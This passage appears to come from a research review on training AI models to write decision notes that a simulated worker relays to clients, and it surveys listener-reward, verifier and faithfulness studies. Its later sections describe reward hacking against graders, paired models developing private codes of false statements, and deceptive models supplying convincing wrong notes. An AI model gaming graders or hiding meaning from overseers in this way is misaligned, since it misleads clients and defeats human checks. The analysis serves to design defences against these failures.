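*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work to the simulated worker. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and had three other models finish it. They rewarded the first model whenever another model reached the same answer. After this training, the first model's outputs disclosed the use of a planted hint about 2.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose slightly.

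These gains disappeared when the researchers used one listener at a time instead of three. Rewarding agreement and correctness together also worked badly, so they trained for each separately. This suggests that a single formula like the one above might not work either. The listeners continued the reasoning instead of retelling it, and the first model earned the reward even if it and the listeners agreed on a wrong answer.

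Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model with a penalty for persuading a listener that a wrong answer was right. The simulated listener accepted or rejected answers to trivia questions according to how confident they sounded. The training ranked accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally high, rejected right answers lower, and accepted wrong answers lowest. When people judged the trained model's answers, they accepted 47 percent fewer wrong ones, without rejecting significantly more right ones.

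The trained model did this partly by hedging when it was unsure and sounding authoritative when it was right. A worker repeating the answer could easily drop both signals, just as people retelling economic forecasts dropped most of the information about reliability. A model trained to give answers that workers pass on would therefore have to express its uncertainty in a form that the worker repeats, such as a question for the customer.

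### When people disagree about the right answer

School maths has an answer key, but many decisions about people don't, such as the Danish caseworker's decision to register her client as sick.

Part of the relay objective would still work. Questions about what the agency decided, which facts it used and the appeal deadline have right answers, whatever anyone thinks of the decision. A grader could also check whether the stated reasons affected the result. Only the penalties for accepting a wrong decision or disputing a right one require someone to know which decisions are wrong.

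Adding errors to the files partly solves this, because a wrong date is wrong under any policy. But a model trained only on such errors might learn to expose wrong dates and incomes while making harsh rules sound reasonable. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to be legible on problems with known answers will also be legible on other subjects, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

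Pres and colleagues' study used judges with conflicting views, which suggests another partial solution. If simulated readers who disagree about welfare policy all understand a note the same way, its meaning is probably clear. Their agreement wouldn't show that the policy is right, and the note should still tell the client how to dispute it.

### When simulated readers differ from staff

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on checking model outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker is correct. Neither approach suits a busy office.

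Kirchner and colleagues provide the best evidence that a small model, the verifier, can stand in for people. They were surprised that solutions easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check. But this worked only for some sizes of verifier. The verifier in their main results was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When they used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. They couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

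Their human judges also had a fairly simple job, with no clients in front of them and no blame for a wrong answer. A simulated worker might accurately repeat a refusal that a real one would soften because the customer is upset. The simulated worker also wouldn't share the beliefs that led European employment counsellors to reject predictions that mentioned a college education. Earlier evidence from medicine is discouraging, since models playing patients identified far more of the relevant conditions than real people did.

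Trying several small models would not remove this problem. Roytburg and colleagues found that their two small reader models largely agreed about which models' reasoning helped most, but such readers could agree with each other and still differ from people.

A simulated worker that remembers every condition will make long, complicated notes look better than they are. A developer could instead make it forget the kinds of details that people forget. An agency could record staff explaining practice cases and compare what they leave out with what the simulated worker leaves out.

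### When outputs exploit the grader

A model may learn to satisfy the grader without helping the reader. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model directly for mentioning planted hints. It mentioned them in 78 percent of the relevant cases, up from 66 percent, but its accuracy fell. It also scored lower on all four sets of test problems on two other measures of faithfulness, which test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning.

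Two models that train together can also develop a private language. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied systems in which one model describes another's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. In all five ordinary training runs on artificial data, the describer and the reconstructor developed codes made up of false statements that the reconstructor still used, and the descriptions scored well despite the falsehoods.

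A reconstructor that hadn't trained with the describer exposed the codes. Between 53 and 89 percent of the coded statements had affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8 to 23 percent affected the new reconstructor's. True statements remained useful to both reconstructors.

A note writer and a simulated worker could develop a code in the same way. The writer might mention a "recent job change" whenever the system was uncertain, and the simulated worker might learn to interpret the phrase as uncertainty and pass that on. The training score would rise, but a real banker would tell the customer that changing jobs had hurt her application. To guard against this, developers could keep the simulated worker fixed during training and test the notes with models that were not used in training. Developers would also need to test the notes with staff and with people hearing the decision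 second-hand before using them with customers.

A sneaky model could supply convincing but wrong notes for the tests with staff. An office would have to keep these notes out of real files and tell staff after the tests which notes were wrong.
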